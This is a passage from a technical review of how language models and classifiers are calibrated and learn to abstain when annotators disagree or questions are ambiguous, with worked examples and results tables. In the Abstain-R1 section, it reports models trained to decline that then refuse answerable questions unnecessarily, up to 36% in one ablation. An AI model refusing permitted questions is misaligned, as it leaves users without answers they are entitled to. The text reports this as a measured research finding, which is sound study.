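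Now suppose that three dermatologists label each image and the hospital keeps the majority label. "Malignant" wins if all three choose it, which has a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343, or if exactly two do, which has a probability of 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The total is 0.784, so the model will converge on 78%. For any odd number of annotators n, the figure is

Σ C(n, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

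where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators from n. The table applies Chow's rule with the earlier threshold of 75%. Its last column gives the expected log loss when the model predicts the opinion of one more dermatologist.

| Label kept for each image | Confidence in "malignant" | Decision at a 75% threshold | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random dermatologist's | 0.70 | Abstain | 0.61 |
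| Majority of 3 | 0.78 | Answer | 0.63 |
| Majority of 5 | 0.84 | Answer | 0.67 |
| Majority of 15 | 0.95 | Answer | 0.93 |

If an error means disagreeing with a randomly chosen dermatologist, abstaining is the right decision. With the earlier penalties of 4 for an error and 1 for abstaining, answering "malignant" has an average penalty of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The models trained on majority labels still answer. With 15 annotators per image, the model predicts the next dermatologist's opinion worse than a model that always gives 50%, whose log loss would be 0.69.

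More images would not help, because they would only bring the model closer to 78%, 84% or 95%. More annotators per image would make the problem worse. In this case, a hospital that can afford 15,000 labels would do better to label 15,000 images once each than to label 1,000 images 15 times each and keep the majority label.

The 78% figure is the chance that a panel of three would call the lesion malignant. It would be the right confidence for a clinic that always follows such a panel, but it would mislead a patient who wants to know how likely a second opinion is to differ.

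### Measuring calibration when people disagree

The usual ECE does not reveal this problem, because researchers compute it against majority labels too. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that the measure is unsuitable for such questions. They consider a model whose probabilities exactly match how annotators divide. On the lesions above, it would give "malignant" 70% but match the majority label every time, for an ECE of 0.30. To bring its ECE to zero, it would have to give "malignant" 100% on lesions about which dermatologists disagree.

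They tested this on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with 100 human votes each on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Some pairs divide people almost evenly. For "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and "The woman is sewing", 35 annotators saw an implication, 34 a contradiction and 31 neither. A perfect model, which reported the human vote shares, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary trained network, looked better calibrated at 0.14, and temperature scaling lowered its error to 0.03.

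The scaled network's probabilities still matched the votes poorly. Baan and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the probabilities and the vote shares, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two match. Scaling reduced this distance only from 0.26 to 0.22, even though they had chosen the best temperature using the test set. They propose measuring this distance for each input, and comparing how spread out the two distributions are and how they rank the labels.

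Tao and colleagues accept the criticism but keep the ECE and change the labels instead. They draw one label at random for each input, in proportion to the votes, and then compute the ECE. They repeat this 100 times and average the results. A perfect model now has an error close to zero, because its 70% predictions match about 70% of the drawn labels. They argue that this measures the overconfidence a user would experience when encountering one opinion at a time.

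This answers the objection about the perfect model, but the result is still an average over many inputs. Suppose dermatologists split 90 to 10 on half of a set of lesions and 50 to 50 on the other half. A model that assigns 70% probability to the majority's label on every lesion has no error by this measure, although it is 20 points off each time. The distance would be 0.20, which reveals the error, but estimating it requires many votes per lesion. The sampled version of the ECE is useful for detecting general overconfidence, while the distance is better for testing whether a model distinguishes the cases people dispute from those they agree on.

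A single probability may also have to represent two different quantities. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) distinguishes a model's chance of being wrong from the share of people who would give each answer. A user who saw only an even split between two labels could not tell whether the model was unsure of the answer or people were evenly divided on it.

### Recalibrating with majority labels

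Tao and colleagues used their version of the ECE to study the effect of recalibrating a trained model on majority labels. One recalibration method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores for the labels by a number T, so a T above 1 lowers the model's confidence and a T below 1 raises it. Developers usually choose T by minimising log loss on a separate set of majority labels.

They prove that this choice of T is too low under certain conditions. Suppose the set contains a group of disputed inputs, a share q of annotators supports the majority label on each, and the model's confidence in that label is already above q. All these predictions count as correct under the majority labels, so the loss on the group keeps falling as T falls. If the labels recorded the disagreement, the loss on the group would be lowest at a higher T, where the confidence is about q. Clear inputs also influence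 T, but the final value is still lower with majority labels. For example, if there are two labels, the model's confidence is 90% and q is 70%, a T of 2.6 lowers the confidence to the correct 70%. With majority labels, a T of 0.5, which raises the confidence to 98.8%, gives a lower loss than a T of 1, and an even lower T reduces the loss further.

Their other proposition is that the error on an input grows with disagreement. They assume that the model's confidence does not depend on how much people disagree, and that the majority's share of the votes falls as the entropy of the votes rises. The proof also requires the confidence to be higher than the majority's share, which these assumptions do not guarantee. For example, a model with a constant 90% confidence is 10 points off when annotators are unanimous and exactly right when 90% of them agree, so its error grows only once agreement falls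 below 90%. A model that became less confident on disputed inputs would also do better than the proposition implies. However, the error did rise steadily with disagreement in the three combinations of data and model that they plotted.

Tao and colleagues illustrate the problem with artificial data in three clusters. Annotators always agree in two of them and split 70 to 30 in the middle one. The researchers trained a small network on majority labels, then applied temperature scaling. This lowered the ECE against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the ECE against the annotator distribution from 6.26% to 9.64%. The chosen temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident. If the clusters are equally large, a network that was certain of every answer would have an ECE of 10% against the annotator distribution, because it would be 30 points too confident on a third of the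 inputs. Scaling brought the network close to that point, but a developer who looked only at majority labels would have considered it a success.

They then ran tests on real disagreement, using ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 51 human labels each. The table shows the ECE against the annotator distribution, in percentage points, for two networks on each dataset. The flexible correction can adjust each label's probability separately, whereas temperature scaling has only one adjustable number.

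| Correction and labels used to fit it | CIFAR-10H: ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10H: ViT-B/16 | ChaosNLI: RoBERTa-Large | ChaosNLI: DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.97 | 4.99 | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| Temperature, majority labels | 4.29 | 4.48 | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| Temperature, all votes | 1.51 | 0.85 | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| Temperature, one random vote per input | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| Flexible, majority labels | 4.46 | 4.70 | 11.55 | 12.69 |
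| Flexible, all votes | 1.25 | 0.72 | 2.57 | 3.19 |
| Temperature, softened majority labels | 1.57 | 2.37 | 4.16 | 2.65 |

The flexible correction did slightly worse than temperature scaling with majority labels, but better with all the votes. The main obstacle was therefore the majority labels, not the simplicity of the correction. One random vote per input worked as well as all 51 or 100, as expected from the lesion example.

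Tao and colleagues also found that the error of temperature scaling on majority labels did not fall as they increased the share of the recalibration set they used from 5% to 100%. With labels that recorded the annotators' disagreement, about 250 images were enough to bring the error on CIFAR-10H below 2 points. When they based each majority label on more annotators, the error rose, just as the model's confidence rises from 78% to 95% in the lesion example.

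In the last row, the researchers softened every majority label by the same amount, based on the model's average uncertainty, without using any information about disagreement. This still removed most of the error that temperature scaling had left, except on CIFAR-10H with ViT-B/16, where it removed about half. Much of the improvement in the other rows may therefore come from lowering confidence in general, not from learning which inputs people dispute. One random vote per input is enough to set a single temperature, but it may not be enough to teach a model to recognise disputed cases.

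Tao and colleagues also report results for skin lesions, but they had to simulate the dermatologists' opinions. On one dataset, fitting the temperature to all the simulated votes instead of majority labels reduced one network's error from 18.7 to 9.8 points. The simulated votes depended only on each lesion's diagnosis, not its image, so all melanomas had the same expected split. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model could learn which lesions divide real dermatologists.

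### Stated confidence on disputed decisions

Those experiments used classifiers, but there is similar evidence from language models. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) asked three small models to judge whether high-school students had shown, in a conversation with a chatbot, that they understood a mathematical idea. Three experts had independently made each of the 2,100 judgments. They were unanimous on 1,887 and split two to one on the other 213. Each model stated its confidence from 0 to 100 after its judgment, and Burleigh scored it against the majority label.

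| Model | Average confidence: unanimous → split | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.909 → 0.833 | 0.051 → 0.209 | 0.876 → 0.620 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.994 → 0.980 | 0.066 → 0.374 | 0.720 → 0.512 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.824 → 0.769 | 0.094 → 0.180 | 0.778 → 0.595 |

All three models were less confident when the experts had disagreed, but not by enough. In a split decision, two of the three experts chose the majority label, so about 67% confidence would be reasonable for predicting one expert's opinion. Even GPT-5.4 nano averaged 77%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 98%. The low AUROCs are harder to interpret because they depend on a majority label that one more expert could have overturned. Burleigh points out that some of the models' apparent miscalibration on these decisions may be appropriate uncertainty.

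Something other than the disagreement itself may cause the drop in confidence. Burleigh suggests that long conversations could both lower a model's confidence and make judging harder for people. The effect also varies between tasks. In Ibrahim and Zaki's politeness test, described earlier, much larger models did not tend to be less confident where people's ratings were more spread out.

### Abstaining when annotators disagree

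One remedy is to train a model on the share of votes each label received. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, tried this with about 42,000 messages, each classified as hateful or not by one to five people. Calibration improved slightly, but the model was still highly confident about many disputed messages. They suggest that this is too few votes per message for a model to learn how a crowd would divide.

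The way they converted votes into training labels may also have contributed. They used a softmax, a formula that turns any set of numbers into probabilities. If they applied it to the raw vote counts, a two-to-one split and a single unopposed vote would both become a label of 73%. The labels would then not reflect some of the differences that the model was supposed to learn.

Khurana and colleagues instead propose a separate system that decides when the model should abstain. The main model learns from majority labels as usual. A second, much smaller model predicts how a crowd would vote, and the system abstains if its probabilities are too far from the main model's. On its own, this rule would let the main model answer when both models' probabilities were evenly divided, so they usually add a penalty for high entropy.

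On 312 test examples from ChaosNLI, the main model could answer 36% with the new system while being right on 90% of those it answered. With an ordinary cut-off on its confidence, it could answer only 8% at the same accuracy. The AUROC rose from 0.67 with the cut-off to 0.76 with the new system. The cut-off had no access to the 100 votes per example that the crowd predictor learned from, so the improvement reflects the value of the votes as well as the method.

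No hate speech dataset had that many votes per message. The researchers therefore trained separate predictors for people who had each labelled more than 2,000 messages, and combined them into an artificial crowd. On ordinary test messages, the crowd did no better than the confidence cut-off (AUROC 0.779 against 0.781). It did better on three unfamiliar collections, but the researchers report results for the group of annotators that worked best on each, which probably makes them somewhat optimistic.

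### Preferences in post-training

Developers often post-train an assistant using a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual annotators' choices in two datasets of such pairs, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. After setting aside pairs on which annotators had at most slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Common reasons included response length, formatting and different readings of an unclear request.

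A standard reward model gives response A a score r_A and response B a score r_B, and predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the model learned that 70% of people prefer A, the gap between the scores would be 0.85, and it would be much larger if nearly everyone agreed. A small gap should therefore indicate disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant. The models trained on majority choices detected strongly disputed pairs in the two datasets with AUROCs of 0.46 and 0.48, slightly worse than chance. Training on every individual choice did not help; the AUROCs were 0.44 and 0.49.

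Keeping the votes is therefore not always enough, partly because a single gap can't distinguish a pair that everyone finds equally good from one that divides people into two opposing camps. The gap should be near zero in both cases. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each response, so that the variance could represent disagreement. These models had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.58 and predicted preferences as accurately as the standard models. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the full distribution of scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.65. These are clear improvements, but the models would still miss many disputed pairs.

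The language models that developers use to grade responses have a similar problem. On MultiPref, one grader picked a winner in 74% of the disputed pairs and 73% of the pairs on which people agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. Graders can also discourage abstention. On unclear requests, one grader's average score was 8.5 out of 10 for responses that covered several readings, but only 6.9 for responses that asked for clarification. In WildBench, Zhang and colleagues found six ambiguous prompts for which one of the models had asked for clarification, and that response lost in five of them. Six cases are very few, but the result fits the view that models often lose points under existing scoring methods for not committing to an answer.

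### When disagreement is error

Majority voting is useful because it corrects accidental errors. Suppose a question has a clear answer and each annotator accidentally chooses a wrong answer 5% of the time. A model trained on single labels would learn 95% confidence in an answer that is certainly right, while one trained on majorities of three would learn 99.3%. In the lesion example, however, majority voting hides real disagreement.

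A few votes per decision aren't enough to distinguish real disagreement from mistakes. In Burleigh's data, 10% of the decisions were split, but the same would happen if every decision had a clear answer and each expert independently made a mistake 3.5% of the time. However, the experts took longer on split decisions, and the models, which hadn't seen the votes, were less confident about them. Purely random mistakes would produce neither pattern, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

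Baan and colleagues acknowledge that separating real disagreement from noise, such as careless annotators' answers, is an important challenge. Error does not seem to explain most disagreement about assistants' responses. Zhang and colleagues classified disputed pairs of responses by hand and found that mistakes in the responses played a part in 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators may miss such mistakes or disagree about how serious they are. Matters of taste were much more common, and differences over length alone affected 38% and 44% of the pairs, respectively.

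The share of experts who choose an answer is not always the probability that it is true, even when the experts are careful. If 70% of dermatologists call each lesion in a group malignant but biopsies find cancer in only half of the group, a model that reports 70% for each lesion is well calibrated to the dermatologists but overconfident about cancer. A hospital with biopsy results should train the model on those. Vote shares are a better target where no such test exists, as with the meaning of a sentence.

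Developers can also drop disputed examples from the training data. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) tests this on a program that detects pedestrians in street photographs. The paper distinguishes labelling errors from images in which nobody can tell whether a shape is a person. Removing the most ambiguous examples reduced false alarms, but the program missed slightly more pedestrians. It did worse on heavily hidden people because many of the discarded examples had shown them. The paper estimates ambiguity with another model instead of collecting new votes, and it does not measure calibration. Dropping disputed cases may improve average accuracy, but it removes examples that could have taught a model to be unsure.

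### Ambiguous wording

When the wording of a question is ambiguous, each reading may have a clear answer. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied whether a model could decide when to answer such questions. They prompted PaLM, a Google language model, to answer each question, first writing out an interpretation if it judged the question ambiguous. To measure the model's confidence, they took its most likely response, drew ten more at random, and calculated the share of those ten that gave the same answer. The table compares this measure with the probability that the model assigns to its response. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions.

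| Model and questions | AUROC: response probability → agreement | Share it could answer at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, clear questions | 0.843 → 0.830 | 44.2% → 45.4% |
| PaLM, AmbigQA | 0.731 → 0.821 | 17.4% → 26.2% |
| Flan-PaLM, clear questions | 0.833 → 0.797 | 70.7% → 71.2% |
| Flan-PaLM, AmbigQA | 0.698 → 0.794 | 27.3% → 52.9% |

Agreement between samples was much more useful than the response probability on AmbigQA, a collection with many ambiguous questions. The comparison puts the response probability at a slight disadvantage, because it also depends on how the interpretation is worded. Cole and colleagues found that smaller models were much less accurate but about as well calibrated.

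These results concern whether an answer is acceptable, not whether the question is ambiguous. Cole and colleagues counted an answer as right if it was correct under any reading, though a stricter test gave similar rankings. Atlanta and Tbilisi are therefore both right answers for the capital of Georgia, but a model that always answers Atlanta has 100% confidence, while one that splits its samples between the two has about 50%. When the researchers tried to predict ambiguity directly, their best method was right 58% of the time on a set in which 53% of the questions were ambiguous. They suggest that most questions are somewhat ambiguous out of context. For example, the answer to which of two football teams has won more games depends on when someone asks.

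Newer models have the same difficulty. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 ways of measuring uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers wrote 539 clear questions and made an ambiguous version of each by removing essential context. Any definite answer to an ambiguous version counted as wrong. A method scores 0 if it ranks answers no better than chance and 1 if it ranks them perfectly. On the clear questions alone, the methods scored between 0.45 and 0.64. Adding the ambiguous versions lowered every method's score, to between 0.34 and 0.45.

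The same 539 topics were also used for questions with several correct answers, such as naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. These questions made the uncertainty estimates too high, because the sampled answers differed even when all of them were right. Ambiguity made the estimates too low. Both results support Lee and colleagues' objection to treating the spread of sampled answers as a sign of ambiguity.

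Knowing whether a question is ambiguous seems to help predict whether a model will answer it wrongly. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested six uncertainty measures and found that they predicted errors better on clear questions than on those with several plausible answers. Adding labels that marked questions as ambiguous improved the predictions, by more than 10 points for some measures. They used both existing labels and ones that a model had predicted. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) describes a method for detecting ambiguity specifically. It tends to give ambiguous questions higher uncertainty than clear ones, though how well it separates them varies between models.

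### Moral dilemmas

People can disagree about what to do in a moral dilemma even when the wording is clear and all the relevant facts are known. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested 28 models on MoralChoice, a survey they created. It has 687 scenarios with a fairly obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 more ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Most models chose the commonsense action in the obvious scenarios and expressed uncertainty in the ambiguous ones, but some had clear preferences even in the ambiguous scenarios.

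This is more encouraging than the poor and uneven results on AbstentionBench's subjective questions, but uncertainty alone is not evidence of good calibration. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reuses the MoralChoice survey and holds that one action is closer to common sense even in the ambiguous scenarios. In one of these, a driver has badly injured a deer and can either kill it to end its pain or drive away. If 90% of people would kill the deer, a model that divided its probability evenly between the two actions would be 40 percentage points off, while a model that strongly preferred killing it might be much closer.

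Checking this requires human answers to the same scenarios. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) uses a different set of scenarios and compares four models' choices on them with those of 30 Chinese university students. With 30 respondents, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the comparison could reveal a large difference between a model and the students but not a moderate one.

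The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. Baan and colleagues warn that votes from one population are not correct for everyone, and that a single set of votes can combine groups with different views. If 90% of people in one country and 10% in another would choose an action, a model trained on equal numbers from each would learn that opinion is evenly divided. That is true of the combined population, but it would mislead users in either country about the views of people around them.

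## How many examples it takes to teach abstention

Ordinary training text contains few examples of people declining to answer, but developers can write their own. These can be answers marked right or wrong, which teach a model to judge how reliable it is, or questions to which the correct response is to decline. Both methods need very few examples compared with pretraining. Researchers have obtained large improvements from about a thousand graded answers, and in one experiment, including a single declined question in the prompt produced much of the improvement.

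### A thousand graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models to estimate the probability that an answer is right. They had each model answer questions from existing datasets, graded the answers, and trained it on the grades. For multiple-choice questions, a program compared the chosen letter with the answer key. For open-ended questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo was given the question and judged whether the model's answer was equivalent to the correct one. On five subjects, GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimate of a model's accuracy differed from human graders' by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 16.8 for a program that searched for the exact wording of the correct answer.

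The researchers tried three designs. The first trains a probe, a small network that takes as input the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes in producing its output), and leaves the model unchanged. The second adds a LoRA adapter so that training can also change the activations. The third keeps the adapter and adds a prompt asking the model whether the answer is correct. This last design did best on open-ended questions, where the probe alone was not enough.

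Kapoor and colleagues trained three chat models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on between 200 and 20,000 graded answers, then tested them on MMLU questions with the answer options removed. About 1,000 examples were enough to beat two simpler methods: asking the model before this training whether its answer was right, and sampling several answers to see if they agreed. Calibration and discrimination both kept improving with more data, but the gains shrank after about 5,000 examples, and 1,000 were almost as good as 20,000. The requirement may be a little higher, because the researchers set aside another 2,000 graded answers for temperature scaling.

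The training method also affected calibration. A penalty that kept the adapted model's predictions close to the original's reduced the average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%. Without the penalty, a model trained on plenty of examples could still be badly calibrated.

When the researchers only prompted Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models for a confidence, the more accurate models had no better ECE and only slightly better AUROC. Even the best of them did much worse than the weakest fine-tuned model, a Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. These models are old, and some recent assistants state their confidence far more accurately, but for that generation, fine-tuning on a thousand graded answers improved confidence estimates more than using a more capable model did.

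So few examples may suffice partly because much of what the model learns is simple, such as which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, which it can learn without checking any answers. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by replacing the answers in the training set with incorrect ones while keeping the original grades, so that only the questions could predict the grades. The resulting model did about as well as a probe trained on the real answers but much worse than the full method, so the full method must also learn something about whether an answer fits its question. This skill also applies to other models' answers, since a trained Mistral model judged a Llama model's answers better than the Llama model did.

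All the training questions had known answers, but the trained models also gave lower confidence than untrained ones to their answers on questions with no known solution, taken from a collection called SelfAware. They still answered these questions, so a developer would have to add a confidence cut-off to make them abstain.

### New subjects and new tasks

A small training set is most useful if what a model learns from it carries over to other material. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, tested whether this happens with GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They used 2,000 training questions from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 2,000 from GSM8K and 800 from TriviaQA. For each question, they sampled ten answers and counted how many agreed with the most common one. They looked up how often answers with that level of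 agreement were right, and trained the model to state roughly that figure as its confidence. On MMLU-Pro, for example, eight matching answers out of ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%. The model learned to repeat its most common answer, right or wrong, so its accuracy barely changed.

They also trained models on a different task, choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. The table shows how well GPT-4.1 mini stated its confidence on three datasets it had not trained on. MetaMedQA contains medical questions and LegalBench contains legal ones. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the ECE.

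| Test | Before training | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67, 0.10 | 0.73, 0.18 | 0.63, 0.13 | 0.76, 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.75, 0.18 | 0.69, 0.27 | 0.79, 0.15 |
| LegalBench | 0.58, 0.33 | 0.63, 0.20 | 0.58, 0.27 | 0.66, 0.15 |

Training a model to state its confidence generally helped on new subjects, though ECE on TruthfulQA did not improve. It made models little better at comparing questions, except on MetaMedQA, where they picked the question they would get right 74% of the time, up from 66%. Training a model to compare questions did not make its stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training on both tasks gave the best discrimination on all three datasets, but it presumably also used more examples, so the variety of tasks may not explain the whole gain.

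The results on familiar subjects look even better, with the ECE on GSM8K falling from 0.75 to 0.04. But Steyvers and colleagues had filtered both the training and test sets, removing many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed. This lowered the model's accuracy, which made the untrained model look more overconfident than it would on an ordinary selection of questions. The filtering may also explain the result on TruthfulQA, since a model trained on questions it often gets wrong could become too cautious on others.

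Learning did not carry over between these two similar tasks, so it may not carry over to abstention, which is a separate task. A model that has learned to say "40%" has not necessarily learned to say "I don't know" or to ask for a dog's weight.

### A small model that explains what is missing

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model to abstain and explain why. In one example, the model is given an equation for x but none for y, and is asked for x² + y. It should respond that it doesn't know and point out that y is undefined. They focused on questions with missing or contradictory conditions, false premises, or answers nobody knows, and left out ambiguously worded ones.

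They began with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an assistant with 3 billion parameters, and had it imitate 4,600 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3. They followed this with reinforcement learning on math problems from a collection of 50,000 pairs, about 30% of them unanswerable in the mix used for training. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the reward was:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
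|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

A second language model judged the explanations by comparing them with a reference. Unlike the calibration reward in RLCR, this scheme explicitly rewards identifying what is missing.

Suppose the model thinks a question has probability u of being unanswerable. If the question is answerable, the model has a 60% chance of getting it right, and if it is not, the model has an 80% chance of explaining why. Answering then earns 0.6(1 − u) on average, and declining earns

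u × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) − (1 − u) = 1.86u − 1.

Declining is better only when u is above about 65%. If the model is sure the question has an answer, it should always guess, even with a 5% chance of being right, because guessing earns 0.05 on average and declining loses 1. The reward therefore encourages abstention on faulty questions but discourages it on unknown facts. A model trained this way would ask for the dog's weight but invent a date for the village school.

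The next table shows results, in percentages, on Abstain-Test, a set of about 2,900 questions that Liang and colleagues compiled. The "gap" is the share of unanswerable questions the model declined minus the share of answerable questions it declined, so it rises only if the model declines more selectively.

| Model | Declined, unanswerable | Declined, answerable | Gap | Declined and explained correctly | Right, answerable |
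|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.4 | 18.8 | −9.4 | 0.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, examples in prompt | 59.2 | 23.2 | 36.0 | 44.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, imitation only | 51.9 | 17.3 | 34.6 | 37.0 | 55.4 |
| Abstain-R1 (3B) | 68.1 | 20.4 | 47.7 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.9 | 11.5 | 45.4 | 30.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, examples in prompt | 66.2 | 15.0 | 51.2 | 60.1 | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.4 | 10.9 | 47.5 | 50.1 | 77.8 |
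| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2 | 8.5 | 43.7 | 46.5 | 78.6 |

Before training, the small model declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. After training on 4,600 examples, it declined more of the unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which are hundreds of times larger. The difference between its rates of declining unanswerable and answerable questions was about the same as DeepSeek-V3's. The comparison favored the small model, though, because the test was built mostly from the same datasets as the training examples and by the same procedure.

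The most surprising rows in the table are those with examples in the prompt. A prompt with five worked examples, only one of them unanswerable, raised the small model's rate of declining unanswerable questions from 9% to 59%, more than imitation training achieved with thousands of examples. With the same prompt, Qwen2.5 32B did better than Abstain-R1 on every measure in the table except the share of unanswerable questions declined, where it was 2 points behind. A developer who can run the larger model might therefore do better with one unanswerable example in the prompt than with a training run. However, the prompt barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model declined, though it greatly improved the model's explanations.

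Training on unanswerable questions also led the model to abstain on answerable ones. When Liang and colleagues left the unanswerable questions out of the training data, the model declined almost nothing and got 67.5% of the answerable questions right, compared with 57.2% for Abstain-R1. Abstain-R1 scored lower because it abstained unnecessarily, not because its answers were worse. It was right on 72% of the answerable questions it attempted, compared with 68% for the other model.

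Removing the penalty for declining answerable questions had a similar effect in the other direction. The model then declined 82% of the unanswerable questions and 36% of the answerable ones. This gap of 46 points is close to the original 48, so the penalty mainly affected how often the model declined and had little effect on how well it distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

### The shortage of mistakes

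Graded answers are useful only if enough of them are wrong. If a model gets 98% of the available questions right, 1,000 graded answers contain just 20 mistakes, and a developer would need 50,000 questions to collect 1,000 mistakes. As models improve, suitable questions become harder to find. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) put the cost of GPQA's 398 science questions at about $120,000, or $300 each. They also report that frontier models' accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to stay difficult, rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year.

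Their solution is to make a model worse on purpose. They took 1,000 easy questions on science and common sense, which their models answered with over 90% accuracy, and impaired each model with either dropout or unlearning. Dropout switches off random parts of the network. Unlearning trains the model in reverse, making it less likely to answer a chosen set of questions correctly. They trained a probe to predict from the impaired model's activations whether its answer was right, then used the probe on the original model. This did not change the original model's answers or accuracy.

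This works only if the impaired model still resembles the original. The average similarity between their activations, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.91 at a dropout rate of 4% but 0.49 at 24%. A probe trained on the model at 24% dropout would learn to detect patterns that the original rarely produces.

Hager and colleagues tested three models on two sets of hard questions, with the probe reading the activations either before or after the model answered. Dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of these 12 cases, and unlearning improved it in 10. For Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, with the probe reading the activations after the answer, dropout cut the ECE from 0.55 to 0.18 but also lowered the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.62. Across the 12 cases, dropout lowered the AUROC as often as it raised it, so it made the probe less confident but no better at finding mistakes.

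On GPQA, the best probe did worse than giving every answer the same confidence. Llama got 24.7% of the questions right, so assigning 24.7% confidence to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.247 × 0.753 = 0.186, while the best probe scored 0.227. The probe is still useful because a developer would not know the accuracy on hard questions in advance. It can also be too cautious on easy questions. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, got 98% of an easy test right, but dropout raised the ECE from 0.07 to 0.27 when the probe estimated confidence before the answer.

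The researchers also tested whether larger models make the shortage worse. A model that gets more answers right tends to have a better Brier score even if its confidence is no more informative, so they compared the three models only on MMLU-Pro questions that all three got right (780) or all three got wrong (656). With accuracy thus fixed at 54%, the Brier score of the ordinary probes got worse as model size rose from 8 to 12 to 14 billion parameters, while that of the probes trained on impaired models stayed fairly stable.

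This fits the idea that a probe has less to learn from a model that makes fewer mistakes, but the comparison covers only three models. They come from different companies, so their training differs as well as their size. The selection also leaves out all the questions on which the models differ, where a good measure of confidence would be most useful.

### Post-training examples that only raise confidence

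The wrong post-training examples can make calibration worse. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models to follow instructions, using data in languages with plenty of text, and tested the models on multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages. In Yoruba, which was not in the instruction data, the models became more confident but no more accurate.

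The averages over all 42 languages show a similar pattern. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 43.1% to 43.9% or 44.0%, depending on the instruction data, while its ECE roughly tripled, from 0.023 to 0.071 or 0.073. Gemma 2 2B gained more accuracy, from 32.6% to 37.2% in one case, but its ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.317. Mistral 7B changed least, and its ECE fell slightly on the other test, which covers 29 languages. This may be why Nakkiran and colleagues found that a version of Mistral 7B was fairly well calibrated after being trained to imitate example responses.

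Without adding examples, Huang and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by softening the training labels, which lowers confidence in all cases. With softened labels, Llama's ECE rose only to 0.032 or 0.038, and Gemma's stayed below 0.05.

### Whether the ability is already there

The effects of a single example in the prompt and of the system prompt in AbstentionBench suggest that models can already decline unanswerable questions but often don't. Two studies from November 2026 looked for this ability inside the models.

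Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of questions that differ only in whether the model should decline. "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" is clear, but without "2006" the question could refer to more than one film. They also paired questions about real things, such as novels, with questions about invented ones, which no model can know anything about. For each kind of pair, they averaged the activations over 64 questions that call for abstention and over 64 that don't, and took the difference to get a direction in activation space. They could shift the model's activations along this direction while it wrote a response.

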